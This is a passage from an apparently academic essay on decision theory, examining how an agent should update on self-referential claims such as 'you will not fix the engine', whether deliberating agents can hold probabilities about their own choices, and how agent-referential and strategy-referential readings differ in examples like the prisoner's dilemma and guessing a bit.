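The designer could also add a seventh possibility, a fault that none of the agent's repairs can fix. If this has probability x and the other six probabilities shrink in proportion, draining the fuel works with probability 0.9(1 − x). The agent pays once x exceeds 1/9, and it believes that its best repair has at most an even chance once x reaches 4/9. This kind of prior takes only one extra line to write and gives the agent some general humility.

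The premises do not rule out this solution, but the designer still has to construct the prior. To choose x, the designer needs to know the agent's existing probabilities, the repairs it could attempt and the price of the mechanic. If the mechanic cost 10 instead of 5, paying would be worth 15 and x would have to exceed 1/3, but the sentence "you will not fix the engine" would not need to change.

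A suitable prior may also stop working when new evidence arrives. Suppose the agent initially gives each fault a probability of one sixth, then hears a noise that is more than twenty times as likely with water in the fuel as with any other fault. Its probability for water rises above 0.8, and it goes back to draining the fuel. An agent that applied the claim to each plan would still pay. Continuing to pay helps only if the speaker was right, because an agent that treats the claim as certain will also ignore strong evidence that a repair would work.

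Outside such small examples, building the prior could be much harder. Dennis points out that a correct model may take years of formal training and practical experience to develop. For the stock market, the designer would need a description of prices and traders from which the agent could derive that its current strategy, and any it might try next, would fail.

### Saying something simpler but false

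Another response is to give the agent a simple statement about the world that leads to the right choice. For the stock market, an obvious candidate is the efficient-market hypothesis, which Dennis states as the claim that there is no predictable way to make money because traders already use every strategy that predictably works. An agent that believed this would leave its savings in the bank. But Dennis considers the hypothesis false when taken literally, because some traders with more knowledge consistently make money.

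A more accurate version is that people with the knowledge and abilities of an ordinary retail trader cannot predictably make money. Dennis counts this as self-referential because it refers to the skills of the particular agent. In almost any market, some purchase would make money and a retail trader is free to make it, but the trader doesn't know which one it is and will probably choose another. The more accurate version is therefore a claim about which strategies the trader will pick, just as the engine claim is about which repair the agent will pick. It differs from "every strategy open to you will fail", which is a claim about the world, like "this engine cannot be fixed".

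Using the false version makes the prior misspecified. This may not harm the decision the designer had in mind, but the agent will use the same belief elsewhere. For example, an agent that thinks nobody can beat the market would see no point in paying a skilled fund manager, even if one were available at a good price.

In the engine example, the designer can't enter the false statement without changing the model. Each of the six faults has a repair that works, so "none of your repairs will work" is false in every world. The prior therefore gives it probability zero, and conditioning on it with Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. The designer would first have to add the seventh possibility, a fault that the agent can't repair. Conditioning on the false statement would then make the agent certain that the engine has that fault and not the real one.

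### Adding the policy to the model

The most direct response is to expand the space of possibilities from worlds to pairs of a policy and a world. The claim is then an event, and the agent can condition on it. Dennis's B(σ), the belief about the world given each policy σ, makes this possible without specifying how probable the agent should consider its own choices.

This works, but the agent must give up the assumption that its policy and the world are independent. After the agent applies the engine claim to every plan, its beliefs about the fault depend on which plan it is considering:

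| Plan under consideration | Water in the fuel | Blocked air intake | Other four faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain the fuel | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Clear the air intake | 0.989 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Pay the mechanic | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

An agent that has been told the engine will stay broken is certain that the fault is not water if it considers draining the fuel, and almost certain that the fault is water if it considers clearing the air intake. Its plan cannot change what is wrong with the engine, and before it heard the claim, its plan gave it no information about the fault. The plan and the fault become dependent because success is a common effect of both, which statisticians call a collider. Information about a collider can make its independent causes dependent. Once the agent knows that its repair will fail, it can rule out the fault which that repair would fix.

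Alternatively, a designer could leave the policy out and model the speaker. The agent would treat the remark as evidence about the engine, as it would a rattling noise. Grünwald and Halpern illustrate this kind of reasoning with the Monty Hall puzzle. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. Suppose the host always opens a door that has a goat and that the contestant didn't pick, choosing at random if there are two. He opens door 3 half the time if the car is behind door 1 and every time if it is behind door 2, so door 2 has a probability of two thirds. If the contestant conditioned only on the car not being behind door 3, the other two doors would seem equally likely.

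To use the engine remark in this way, the agent needs to know how likely the speaker is to make it under each fault. Suppose the speaker makes it 1 per cent of the time if the fault is water, and always if it is anything else. After hearing it, the agent gives water a probability of about 0.08 and the air intake about 0.83. Since the air intake's probability is above 0.8, the agent clears it. Again, the agent has mainly learned that its first plan was wrong. To make it learn that its next plan will also fail, the designer would have to model a speaker who anticipates what the agent will do after hearing the remark, which brings the agent's policy back into the model.

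Larger spaces are also difficult to build. Grünwald and Halpern point out that the relevant probabilities are often unclear, and sometimes so are the possibilities themselves. Judy Benjamin would have needed a list of everything headquarters might have said and under what conditions it would say each thing. She almost certainly had no such list before the call, and might not have known she needed one until she heard the message.

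### How much the argument rules out

The four premises imply that nobody can state the claim directly to an agent whose prior covers only worlds. Such an agent can still believe that it will fail. The agent that assigns probability one sixth to each fault, for example, calculates from its prior that any repair it tries will probably fail.

But there is a limit to how pessimistic such an agent can be about all its plans at once. The probabilities of the six faults must add up to 1, so at least one repair must have a chance of one sixth or more of working. An agent that applies the claim to each plan gives all six repairs zero chance of working. A belief about the engine alone can match this only if the agent is certain of some seventh fault, and so gives the real fault a probability of zero.

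Dennis also makes a stronger practical claim, that in some problems a standard Bayesian specification would need "excessive and impractical detail". This claim is about the length of a suitable prior, and the four premises do not establish it. The engine example does not establish it on its own either, since "the timing is off" is as short as "you will not fix the engine" and leads to a better result. The stock market example gives the claim more support, because the agent has far more strategies to try than the six repairs in the engine example, and a designer may know that the agent will lose money without being able to explain why each strategy would fail.

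## Whether a deciding agent can hold probabilities about its own choice

An agent can condition on "you will not fix the engine" if it has an ordinary prior over policy–world pairs instead of a prior over worlds. But this prior also gives each policy a probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it. The agent therefore has a definite degree of belief that it will drain the fuel while it is still deciding whether to do so. Some philosophers say that a deciding agent cannot or should not have such a degree of belief.

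Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Its other main defender, Wolfgang Spohn, wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things one can do as one pleases. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that an agent choosing among options gives none of them a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all.

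Both versions concern only the choice the agent is making now. Levi allows an agent to predict what it will do tomorrow, just as it might predict what someone else will do.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that the thesis rules out Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns a probability to every proposition, including those about the agent's own acts. A designer who adds policies to the model as ordinary propositions would be building the kind of agent Jeffrey describes. Rabinowicz thinks a more cautious version of Jeffrey's theory could leave out probabilities for the agent's own acts.

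### Bets on one's own choice

The main arguments for the strong thesis rely on measuring belief by betting. If someone is equally willing to pay or accept 90 for a ticket worth 200 if it rains and nothing otherwise, their betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45. On the usual view, this is also their degree of belief that it will rain.

Spohn argues that betting rates cannot measure an agent's degrees of belief about its own acts. In an example Rabinowicz uses to reconstruct the argument, an agent would need a bonus of more than 4 to prefer act A to act B. A ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 if the agent does A offers a profit of 5, so the agent buys it and does A. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to prize, but its profit of 2 is too small, so the agent refuses it. Whether the agent buys a ticket depends only on the profit, so it has no betting rate for A. If degrees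 of belief are betting rates, it has no degree of belief that it will do A.

Levi's argument applies to the engine case. Suppose the agent values paying the mechanic at 20 and its best repair at 12.5, and someone offers it a ticket that pays 10 if it pays the mechanic. The agent can buy the ticket and then pay the mechanic, so it profits at any price below 10 and loses nothing at 10. Its betting rate for paying the mechanic is therefore 1. If this is also its degree of belief, the agent is certain that it will choose the better option.

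Levi holds that if an agent is certain it won't perform an act, that act is not available to it. Only the best options would then be available, so rules of rational choice would never exclude any of them. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent should have probabilities for its options.

Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to buy the ticket and pay the mechanic without being willing to buy the ticket considered on its own. An agent that doubts it will pay the mechanic has reason not to spend 10 on a ticket that can return at most 10. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but will not accelerate if they doubt they will change lanes.

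Levi replies that this doubt does not apply to the example. Buying the ticket and paying the mechanic is one of the agent's options, and an agent with an option believes that it will carry out that option if it chooses to. Considering the bet on its own would mean treating the payment as outside the agent's control, and then the agent would not be deliberating about the payment.

Levi's reply is convincing about the combined option, but it also suggests that the betting rate is a poor measure of belief here. The rate is 1 because the agent can make sure it wins the bet, whatever it previously thought it would do. Levi says the argument depends on equating the betting rate with the degree of belief. Rabinowicz rejects equating the two when the offer of a bet changes the probability of the event.

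Rabinowicz also describes a betting arrangement that would avoid the distortion. The agent agrees on a price C for a ticket that pays S if it does A, but has no idea whether it will have to buy or sell the ticket. If P is its degree of belief that it will do A, buying is worth PS − C and selling is worth C − PS. One of these is negative unless C = PS. An agent that judges the deal by its lower value therefore accepts only at that price, which is 7 if P is 0.7 and the prize is 10. The deal gives it no extra reason to do A, because it might be either the buyer or the seller. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare, so the arrangement would be hard to use in practice.

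### Whether these probabilities have a use

Spohn also argues, more simply, that an agent chooses the act it likes most, however probable that act is, so there is no point in assigning the agent probabilities for its own acts. Levi agrees, saying that an agent could have such probabilities without incoherence but they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. This claim is weaker than the one Rabinowicz set out to refute, which was that such probabilities lead to contradiction.

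Rabinowicz replies that uselessness is not a reason to discard a belief. Someone may have good evidence on Monday about what they will choose on Friday, and beginning to deliberate on Friday does not undermine that evidence. An agent may also save effort by using these probabilities to spend less time on unattractive options it is unlikely to choose.

An agent's probabilities about its own choice may also explain why some decisions are unstable. In Death in Damascus, a traveller believes that Death has probably predicted which of two cities they will visit and is waiting there. As they lean towards Damascus, they become more confident that Death is there, which makes the other city more attractive. If they then lean towards the other city, Damascus becomes more attractive for the same reason.

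The decision theorist James Joyce accepts that an agent's beliefs about its own choice do not help to justify an act, but thinks they help to explain how a decision causes the act. In his view, an agent cannot see itself as free to perform an act unless it believes that its decision will bring it about.

These replies show that act probabilities have some uses, but they leave most of Spohn's point intact. To compare the expected utility of two policies, an agent needs to know how each would turn out, but ordinarily not how likely it is to choose them.

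### What counts as a credence

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the thesis outright. One of his objections is that it creates gaps in an agent's credences every time the agent deliberates. Suppose a diner thinks in the afternoon that there is an even chance of choosing red wine at dinner. According to the thesis, this credence disappears when the diner begins to deliberate, and a new one appears when the diner decides. Neither change happens by conditioning on evidence.

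Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, discuss several of Hájek's examples. In one, someone predicts what an unidentified agent will do, then discovers that they are that agent. It seems odd that this discovery should leave them without a prediction. It also seems odd that onlookers could assign probabilities to a choice when the person choosing could not, since that person usually has better evidence about their own mind.

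Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. Before lunch, Miss Marple is 75 per cent confident that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence and spends the afternoon thinking about it. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75 per cent confident, and nobody can yet say what her new credence will be. Meanwhile, a constable who has not seen the evidence may have a settled credence, although he knows less than she does. The comparison is imperfect, because Marple has learned something about the murder, while the diner has only started to make a decision.

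Liu and Price explain that difference through what philosophers call transparency. Someone who wants to know whether they now believe that it is raining normally considers the weather, without first examining their own mind. Similarly, someone asked what they will do normally considers what to do, and so treats a question about themselves as a question about their options.

*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019) also argues that much of the dispute is about the meaning of "credence". It compares Frank Ramsey's theory of belief to a row of switches, each of which accepts or declines a bet. The pattern of settings reveals what the agent believes about the world. It cannot reveal a credence about how the agent will set one of those switches, because a bet on that setting adds a reward for choosing it.

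But the model is easy to extend. Liu and Price imagine an agent with a digital assistant that continually estimates what the agent will do. If the assistant's estimates count as the agent's credences whenever the agent has none of its own, the agent has credences about its present options and the thesis is false. Liu and Price see Joyce's disagreement with Levi as similar, because Joyce counts intentions as a kind of belief and Levi does not. Joyce also holds that a deliberating agent may ignore its evidence about what it is likely to do, which is close to what supporters of the thesis wanted to say.

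For an artificial agent, part of the dispute is a matter of design, because a designer can include a component that predicts the agent's actions. Some formal models have one. Whether those predictions should affect the choice is still a substantive question.

### Predicting a choice and predicting its success

The thesis is about an agent's predictions of its own choices, such as "I will drain the fuel". "You will not fix the engine" predicts the result of the agent's choice, and an agent can be unsure of the result even when it fully controls the choice.

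In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) explains why the description of an option should leave out facts the agent is unsure of. Suppose someone finds a bush of blueberries but thinks they might be poisonous tutsan berries. This person is able to eat a blueberry, but if "eat a blueberry" were one of the options, its expected utility would ignore the risk of poisoning. The option should instead be "eat a berry from this bush".

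"Fix the engine" would be a bad description of an option for the same reason. One of the six repairs would work, so the agent can fix the engine, but it doesn't know which repair that is. If "fix the engine" were on its list, the agent would value it at 25 and ignore the risk of choosing the wrong repair. The list should instead contain each of the six repairs and paying the mechanic.

The strong thesis allows predictions of the form "if I drain the fuel, it will probably work". However, Rabinowicz points out that it also rules out unconditional predictions of anything that depends on the choice. If E is an event and A is an option, the rules of probability imply that

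P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

whenever the denominator is not zero. Suppose the agent is choosing only between draining the fuel and paying the mechanic, and has not yet heard the claim. It believes that draining the fuel has a 0.9 chance of working, and if it pays the mechanic it has no chance of fixing the engine itself. If it also gives an overall probability of 0.45 to fixing the engine itself, it must give a probability of 0.45/0.9, or one half, to draining the fuel. Someone who denies that the agent has a probability for draining the fuel must therefore also deny that it has an overall probability of success.

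This problem disappears if the agent applies the engine claim to every plan. Its chance of fixing the engine is then zero whichever of the seven options it takes, and the denominator in the formula is also zero. The agent can therefore be certain that it will not fix the engine, even if it has no probabilities for what it will do. Similarly, if the chance of success is at most one half under every policy, the overall chance is at most one half.

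The thesis therefore casts doubt on forecasts of the agent's choice and on overall estimates of success that depend on such forecasts, but not on a claim that the agent will fail whichever policy it adopts.

### A marathon the agent may not finish

It is sometimes hard to separate a choice from its success. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler consider someone who wants to run a marathon that allocates places by lottery. The chance of getting a place is 80 per cent. If the person gets one and nothing outside their control prevents them from running, the chance that they will run is also 80 per cent, so a bookmaker would offer the same odds on both.

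Marušić and Schwenkler argue that the runner should treat uncertainty about getting a place differently from uncertainty about giving up. The runner cannot decide to get a place, so the sensible decision is "if I get a place, I will run". But the runner cannot sensibly decide to run on condition that they do not give up, because giving up is something they would do themselves. An injured ankle would be a reason to withdraw, but merely wanting to stay in bed would not.

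The runner should still take the difficulty into account. They might join a training group, or watch films about running in the week before the race to keep up their motivation. Marušić and Schwenkler object to using the difficulty to predict what the runner will do. A runner who did this would have to conclude, "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20% chance that I won't", which Marušić and Schwenkler consider incoherent.

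They argue that intentions and beliefs also have to fit together, so "I will run" conflicts with a belief that one may fail even if it expresses an intention. They do accept that the 20 per cent risk can prevent the runner from knowing that they will run. Similarly, someone who often makes mistakes in arithmetic may not know the answer to a sum even after working it out correctly.

Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* discusses a harder version from Marušić's earlier work, where the runner has kept only about 30 per cent of past resolutions to exercise. Vavova compares this runner with one who always keeps such resolutions but has a 30 per cent chance of winning a place by lottery. A bookmaker should treat the two alike. But if the first runner treats their weak resolve like a lottery, they are treating something under their control as if it were not, and may cause their own failure.

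In Vavova's view, evidence such as the record still matters to someone who is deliberating, like the runner, but in a different way from how it matters to an observer. A smoker who knows how hard it is to quit, for example, can arrange support and avoid starting the attempt in a stressful month.

In Dennis's terms, the answer depends on how much the policy covers. If it covers every training session until the race, then giving up after a month is a different policy from carrying on, and "you will give up" is a forecast of the agent's choice. The agent could refute that forecast by carrying on, so the forecast fails Dennis's test of unilateral consistency.

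If the policy covers only today's decision about whether and how to begin, a later lapse is part of the world. "You will probably give up if you train alone" is then a prediction about whether a policy will succeed, and the agent can respond by joining a group. Levi's version of the thesis permits this prediction because it allows an agent to predict its later choices. Levi also argues that making a series of choices is not equivalent to choosing a complete plan at the start.

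But this treats the runner's later self as something to predict, which Marušić and Schwenkler warn against. Ramsey saw the difficulty too, and says in a passage Liu and Price quote that a person can treat their future voluntary action as a question to investigate only by "dissociating" their future self. The engine case is simpler because determination cannot make the wrong repair work.

### Beliefs for each possible policy

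Dennis's model avoids much of this dispute because its agent can choose between policies without assigning them probabilities. The agent needs only B(σ), its belief about the world given each policy σ, and it updates each of these beliefs separately when it hears a claim.

Both sides of the debate can accept conditional beliefs about the consequences of each option. Ramsey thought a person deciding whether to do p could have a degree of belief in q given p without having one in p. Levi accepts theories that use the probabilities of consequences given each option. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could have these conditional probabilities without assigning probabilities to its acts, provided that some complete and consistent set of probabilities could fill the gaps.

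Updating each belief separately can give a different result from conditioning on the whole set of policy–world pairs. Suppose that before hearing the claim about the engine, the agent thinks it is equally likely to drain the fuel or pay the mechanic. The claim has a 0.1 chance of being true if the agent drains the fuel, and is certain to be true if the agent pays. If the agent conditions its full prior on the claim, the probability that it will drain the fuel falls from 0.5 to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, because it has treated the claim partly as evidence that it will pay the mechanic.

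Dennis's policy-by-policy update does not use this information. It gives the agent an estimate of how well draining the fuel would work, but not of how likely the agent is to drain it. This is consistent with Joyce's view that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do.

This approach does not show that act probabilities are meaningless or forbidden. Dennis informally introduces an agent's beliefs as a joint distribution over policies and worlds, which would include a probability for each policy. In one version of guess the bit, Dennis assigns probability one third to each of three procedures the agent might use to choose its policy. An opponent of act probabilities could remove these numbers without changing the belief about the world that goes with each policy.

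A designer also needs the probabilities in the right form. B(σ) gives the probability of a world if the agent adopts a policy, but the available information often gives the probability of a policy in a given world. Levi makes this point about Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent knows that it will take one box with probability 0.99 if the predictor expected one box, and with probability 0.01 if the predictor expected two. To work out how likely the million is to be there if it takes one box, the agent also needs a probability for the prediction itself.

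If the agent thinks there is a 0.01 chance that the predictor expected one box, then the chance that it will take one box is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0198. Half of that comes from cases in which the predictor expected one box, so the probability of the million, given that the agent takes one box, is only one half. The calculation also gives the agent a probability for its own choice, which Levi considers a reason to doubt that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem. A designer can avoid the issue by specifying the probability of each prediction given each choice, but must have a reason for those probabilities.

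The agent can easily update each policy separately if it applies the claim to whichever policy it is considering. If the claim applies only to the policy the agent will adopt, the agent generally needs to know which policy that is before it can update. It would have to predict its choice with certainty while still deciding, which even the weak thesis rules out.

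## Two readings of the same claim

Suppose an agent is thinking of buying airline shares and hears "you will not make money on the stock market". If it buys them, it should expect to break even at best. It is less clear what it should expect if it buys bank shares instead. The speaker may have meant that the agent would do badly with any shares it picked. Or the speaker may have known which shares the agent would end up buying and that those shares would fall, in which case other shares might do well.

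Dennis describes claims like this as clear about what will happen but ambiguous about what would happen otherwise. A claim's truth depends only on the agent's actual policy and the actual world. But the agent chooses a policy by comparing it with others, so it also needs beliefs about the policies it will not adopt.

The claim can be read in two ways. Under the agent-referential reading, it is true of whatever policy the agent considers, so the bank shares would fail too. Under the strategy-referential reading, it is true only of the policy the agent actually adopts. The agent uses that policy to infer what the world must be like, then considers how its other policies would do in the same world.

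### How each reading changes the agent's beliefs

Let B be the agent's belief before it hears the claim and B′ its belief afterwards. Under the agent-referential reading, an agent considering policy σ applies Bayes' rule like this:

P_B′(w | σ) = P_B((σ, w) ∈ F | w, σ) · P_B(w | σ) / P_B((σ, w) ∈ F | σ)

The first factor on the right is 1 if the claim is true of σ in world w and 0 otherwise, so this is ordinary conditioning, done separately for each policy.

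The strategy-referential formula tests each world against the adopted policy, opt(B′), even while the agent is considering some other policy σ:

P_B′(w | σ) = P_B((opt(B′), w) ∈ F | w, σ) · P_B(w | σ) / P_B((opt(B′), w) ∈ F | σ)

B′ now appears on both sides, which is the circularity described earlier.

The grid for guess the bit has three worlds: the bit is 0, a fair coin toss, or 1. Suppose the claim is "you will do no better than chance" and the agent's policy is to always guess 0. The claim rules out a bit of 0 and leaves the other two worlds. Under the strategy-referential reading, the same two worlds remain when the agent considers always guessing 1, which would win at least half the time. Under the agent-referential reading, the agent starts again with the row for guessing 1, where the claim rules out a bit of 1, so guessing 1 wins at most half the time.

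The strategy-referential reading therefore copies one row of the grid into all the others. The result fills whole columns, so once the adopted policy is settled, the claim works like a claim about the world alone. The policy is not yet settled in this example, because an agent that believed guessing 1 was better would stop guessing 0.

The two readings always agree about what actually happens, since the formulas are identical when σ is the adopted policy. They also agree about every other policy if the claim is only about the world. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, gives an example with an oracle, meaning any source that reliably reports future events because it has somehow observed them. A bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, so it gains $25 on average. The oracle reports that the coin will land tails. The agent's choice has no effect on the coin, so betting would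 lose $50 on either reading.

### A prisoner's dilemma with a matching opponent

The readings lead to opposite choices in the prisoner's dilemma when the claim is "your opponent will play the same strategy as you". The agent's payoffs are again 2 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Let d be the agent's probability of defecting and e the opponent's. Averaging the four payoffs gives an expected utility of

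U = 2 + d − 2e

The agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever the opponent does, and loses 2 if the opponent defects.

Under the agent-referential reading, the opponent matches every policy the agent considers, so e = d. The expected utility is then 2 − d, which is highest when d is zero, so the agent cooperates.

Under the strategy-referential reading, the opponent matches only the policy the agent adopts. Call that policy's probability of defecting d*. The agent now maximises 2 + d − 2d*, and since it treats d* as fixed while it considers other values of d, it does best with d = 1. The adopted policy must therefore be to defect, so d* is also 1. The values of three policies under each reading are:

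| Policy considered | Agent-referential value | Strategy-referential value |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 |

An agent that uses the agent-referential reading cooperates and gets 2, and one that uses the strategy-referential reading defects and gets 1. Each sees its opponent make the same move, so the claim is true in both cases and no one can tell from the outcome which reading was right.

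Dennis gives no prior for this example. The agent can apply Bayes' rule to a policy only if its prior gives some probability to an opponent that matches that policy. If the agent is sure that the opponent has already settled on one move or the other, no opponent it considers possible matches the coin toss. But the agent can still compare cooperating with defecting, and the values of those two policies don't change.

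### A copy and a chalkboard

Dennis thinks each reading is reasonable for a different kind of opponent. In one version of the game, the opponent is an exact copy of the agent that decides with the same program. If the agent cooperated, the copy would too, which supports the agent-referential reading. The essay *Can you control the past?* goes further, arguing that if two perfect software twins received exactly the same inputs, each could in a sense control the other's move without causing it, as if a person could move an arm in another room by moving their own.

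In the other version, the opponent's move is a word that somebody wrote on a chalkboard long ago after tossing a coin. The word happens to match what the agent will do, but it would stay the same if the agent changed its mind. This supports the strategy-referential reading.

Dennis draws a causal graph for each version, with arrows from causes to effects. In the version where the opponent is a copy of the agent, two arrows leave the source code that both players share. One leads to the agent's procedure for choosing, then to its policy, and then to its utility. The other leads to the opponent's move, which also affects the agent's utility. The source code is equally likely to be a program that always cooperates or one that always defects. If the agent learns that its policy is to cooperate, it can infer which program it is running and therefore what the copy will do.

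The graph for the chalkboard has no shared source code. The agent's procedure leads to its policy and then to its utility, and a separate arrow runs from the chalkboard to the utility. Dennis sets the word on the board to "defect" with certainty, so when the agent considers cooperating, it still expects the opponent to defect. A coin decided the word, so the agent should give each word a probability of one half before hearing the claim, and the certainty can only come from the claim. The agent then learns that the board matches its policy, works out that defecting is better whichever word is on the board, and concludes that the word is "defect".

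Dennis calls the two readings analogous to evidential and causal decision theory. Under the agent-referential reading, the agent's belief about the opponent depends on the policy it is considering, while under the strategy-referential reading it has the same belief for all policies. But Dennis's agent follows the evidential rule under both readings, and only the beliefs that go into the rule differ.

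The chalkboard example shows that the match is not exact. Suppose the agent at first thinks it might make either move and the board might say either word. An oracle then tells it that its move and the word are the same, so either both are "cooperate" or both are "defect". A thoroughly evidential agent would treat its own cooperation as proof that the board says "cooperate", and would cooperate. The argument for defecting depends on the causal assumption that the word on the board stays the same whatever the agent does.

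Some causal theories don't fit the strategy-referential reading either. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, trace the dispute over Newcomb's problem to the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Such an action is an intervention, which sets the agent's choice from outside, so the choice no longer carries information about its usual causes. A causal agent that has also heard a claim about the result must combine the claim with the intervention, and the order can matter. According to Gallow, an agent following orthodox causal decision theory conditions on the claim first and then supposes the act. Gallow contrasts this with the theory Hitchcock (2015) developed in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* for situations involving crystal balls and time travellers. In Hitchcock's theory, the agent supposes the act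 first and then conditions on the claim, as in the agent-referential formula.

These rules give the following choices in Dennis's two versions of the game, if the agent facing the copy knows about the shared program but has heard no oracle:

| Decision rule | Copy of the agent | Chalkboard, after the oracle's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Orthodox causal | Defect | Defect |
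| Hitchcock's causal theory | Defect | Cooperate |

An agent following Hitchcock's theory defects against its copy because an intervention on the agent's move would not change the copy's move. The agent cooperates in the chalkboard case because the oracle's claim is about the match itself, and the agent applies that claim to each move in turn. Someone can therefore accept the agent-referential reading of an oracle's claim without being an evidential decision theorist.

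Dennis also warns against choosing a reading from the causal graph. Hitchcock's "Banana" example has the same graph as the game against a copy, but Dennis says the agent-referential reading would be wrong for it. He leaves the explanation to future work.

Everitt and colleagues describe two problems that raise a similar difficulty. In Newcomb's problem, a hidden state influences both the agent's choice and the payoff, and the choice also affects the payoff. Their toxoplasmosis problem has the same causal graph. The hidden state is whether the agent has a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats and gives them unpleasant symptoms. Somebody hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and cannot cause an infection, but people with the parasite are more likely to pet it. Evidential decision theory recommends leaving the kitten alone, and causal decision theory recommends petting it.

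Newcomb's problem might suggest that evidential decision theory is generally better, and Everitt and colleagues include this problem to counter that impression. Many people would find it odd to refuse a kitten to avoid bad news about an infection they either have or don't have. The game against a copy seems different, perhaps because the copy chooses its move by the same reasoning the agent is now using. A causal graph has an arrow in both cases but doesn't show what kind of process the arrow represents.

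### How a claim links independent things

Dennis argues that a self-referential claim by itself connects the agent's policy with the world, even if the two were independent before, because the claim describes a collider, a common effect of both. On this account, the difference between the readings also matters outside the rare cases where predictors or copies connect the agent's choice with the world before anyone makes a claim.

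In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern explains colliders with a case of food poisoning. Fiona eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers, so the state of one kitchen is no evidence about the state of the other. The next day she is ill. If she then learns that the lunch was safe, she should become more confident that the dinner was contaminated.

For example, suppose each meal has a 10 per cent chance of being contaminated, and a contaminated meal would certainly make Fiona ill. If nothing else could have caused her illness, then when she falls ill she should put the probability that the dinner was contaminated at 0.1/0.19, or about 53 per cent. This rises to 100 per cent when she learns that the lunch was safe. The two suppliers still have no influence on each other, but the illness links them in Fiona's beliefs because she knows that at least one of them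 must explain it.

In the same way, an agent that knows its guess is wrong can work out the bit from the guess.

Causal decision theory removes this link for some colliders by treating the choice as an intervention. In another of Stern's examples, Muggsy lives on a planet where two genetic conditions cause shortness. One also makes people likely to smoke, and the other makes them likely to get lung cancer. Smoking is harmless there, but Muggsy finds it unpleasant. He knows he is short. If he doesn't smoke, he probably lacks the smoking condition, so his shortness is more likely to come from the cancer condition. An evidential agent in his place therefore has a reason to smoke. But if Muggsy treats his choice as an intervention, he learns nothing about his genes from it and no longer has that reason.

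Intervening doesn't help when the agent's choice is one of the causes of the collider. Stern takes an example from the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga in which a burglar picks one of 1,000 houses at random and breaks down the door if necessary. An infallible crystal ball shows the agent that its own front door will be down in the morning. This makes a burglary likely, unless the agent kicks the door down itself, in which case the chance is only 1 in 1,000. Treating the kick as an intervention doesn't remove this link between the kick and the burglary, because the kick would still bring the door down and so explain what the crystal ball showed.

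Claims such as "you will guess wrong" have this structure, because the agent's policy helps cause the result they describe. Stern argues that the usual causal treatment can still make the agent's choice look like evidence about things the choice does not affect.

### Guessing the bit in one of the worst worlds

Dennis works through the smallest example of this effect with the claim "the world is one of the worst for your policy". The agent guesses a bit, which is 0 or 1 with probability one half each. It might be running any of three procedures, each with probability one third: always guessing 0, always guessing 1, or tossing a fair coin. The procedure and the bit are independent, so each of the six combinations has probability one sixth.

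The claim is false only if the agent always guesses 0 and the bit is 0, or always guesses 1 and the bit is 1, so it rules out two of the six combinations. Conditioning on it gives each of the other four a probability of one quarter:

| Procedure | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| Toss a coin | ¼ | ¼ |
| Always guess 1 | ¼ | 0 |

Each column still adds up to one half, so the agent learns nothing about the bit from the claim alone. But the procedure and the bit are no longer independent. Someone who learns that the agent always guesses 0 can be certain that the bit is 1.

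If the agent tosses a coin, each value of the bit should have a probability of one half. Dennis gives one third for each, which cannot be right because the stated prior has only two worlds and their probabilities must add up to 1. One third would be correct if the prior also contained a third, equally likely world in which the bit was a fair coin toss. The mistake does not affect which policy the agent chooses.

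Under the agent-referential reading, the agent applies the claim to each policy it considers. When it considers guessing 0, it believes that the bit is 1, and when it considers guessing 1, it believes that the bit is 0. It therefore expects a utility of 0 from either policy. When it considers guessing 0 with probability p, it believes that the bit is the one it is less likely to guess. Its expected utility is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest when p is one half, so the agent chooses its guess by tossing a fair coin.

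Under the strategy-referential reading, the link is between the bit and the procedure the agent is really running. An agent that always guesses 0 can infer that the bit is 1, and this remains its belief when it considers guessing 1 instead. The value of each policy therefore depends on which procedure the agent has:

| Policy considered | Agent-referential value | Strategy-referential value if the agent always guesses 0 | Strategy-referential value if it tosses a coin | Strategy-referential value if it always guesses 1 |
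|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Toss a coin | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Guess 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |

An agent that always guesses 0 would do better to guess 1, and vice versa. An agent that kept changing its mind would be in the same position as the traveller in Death in Damascus. Of the three procedures, only the coin toss is a best response to the belief it produces.

Both readings therefore allow the agent to toss a coin, but for different reasons. Under the agent-referential reading, the coin toss is better than any other policy. Under the strategy-referential reading, an agent that tosses a coin would do just as well by guessing 0 or 1, so it has no reason to do anything else and no reason to prefer the coin toss.

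### Whether a considered plan is good evidence

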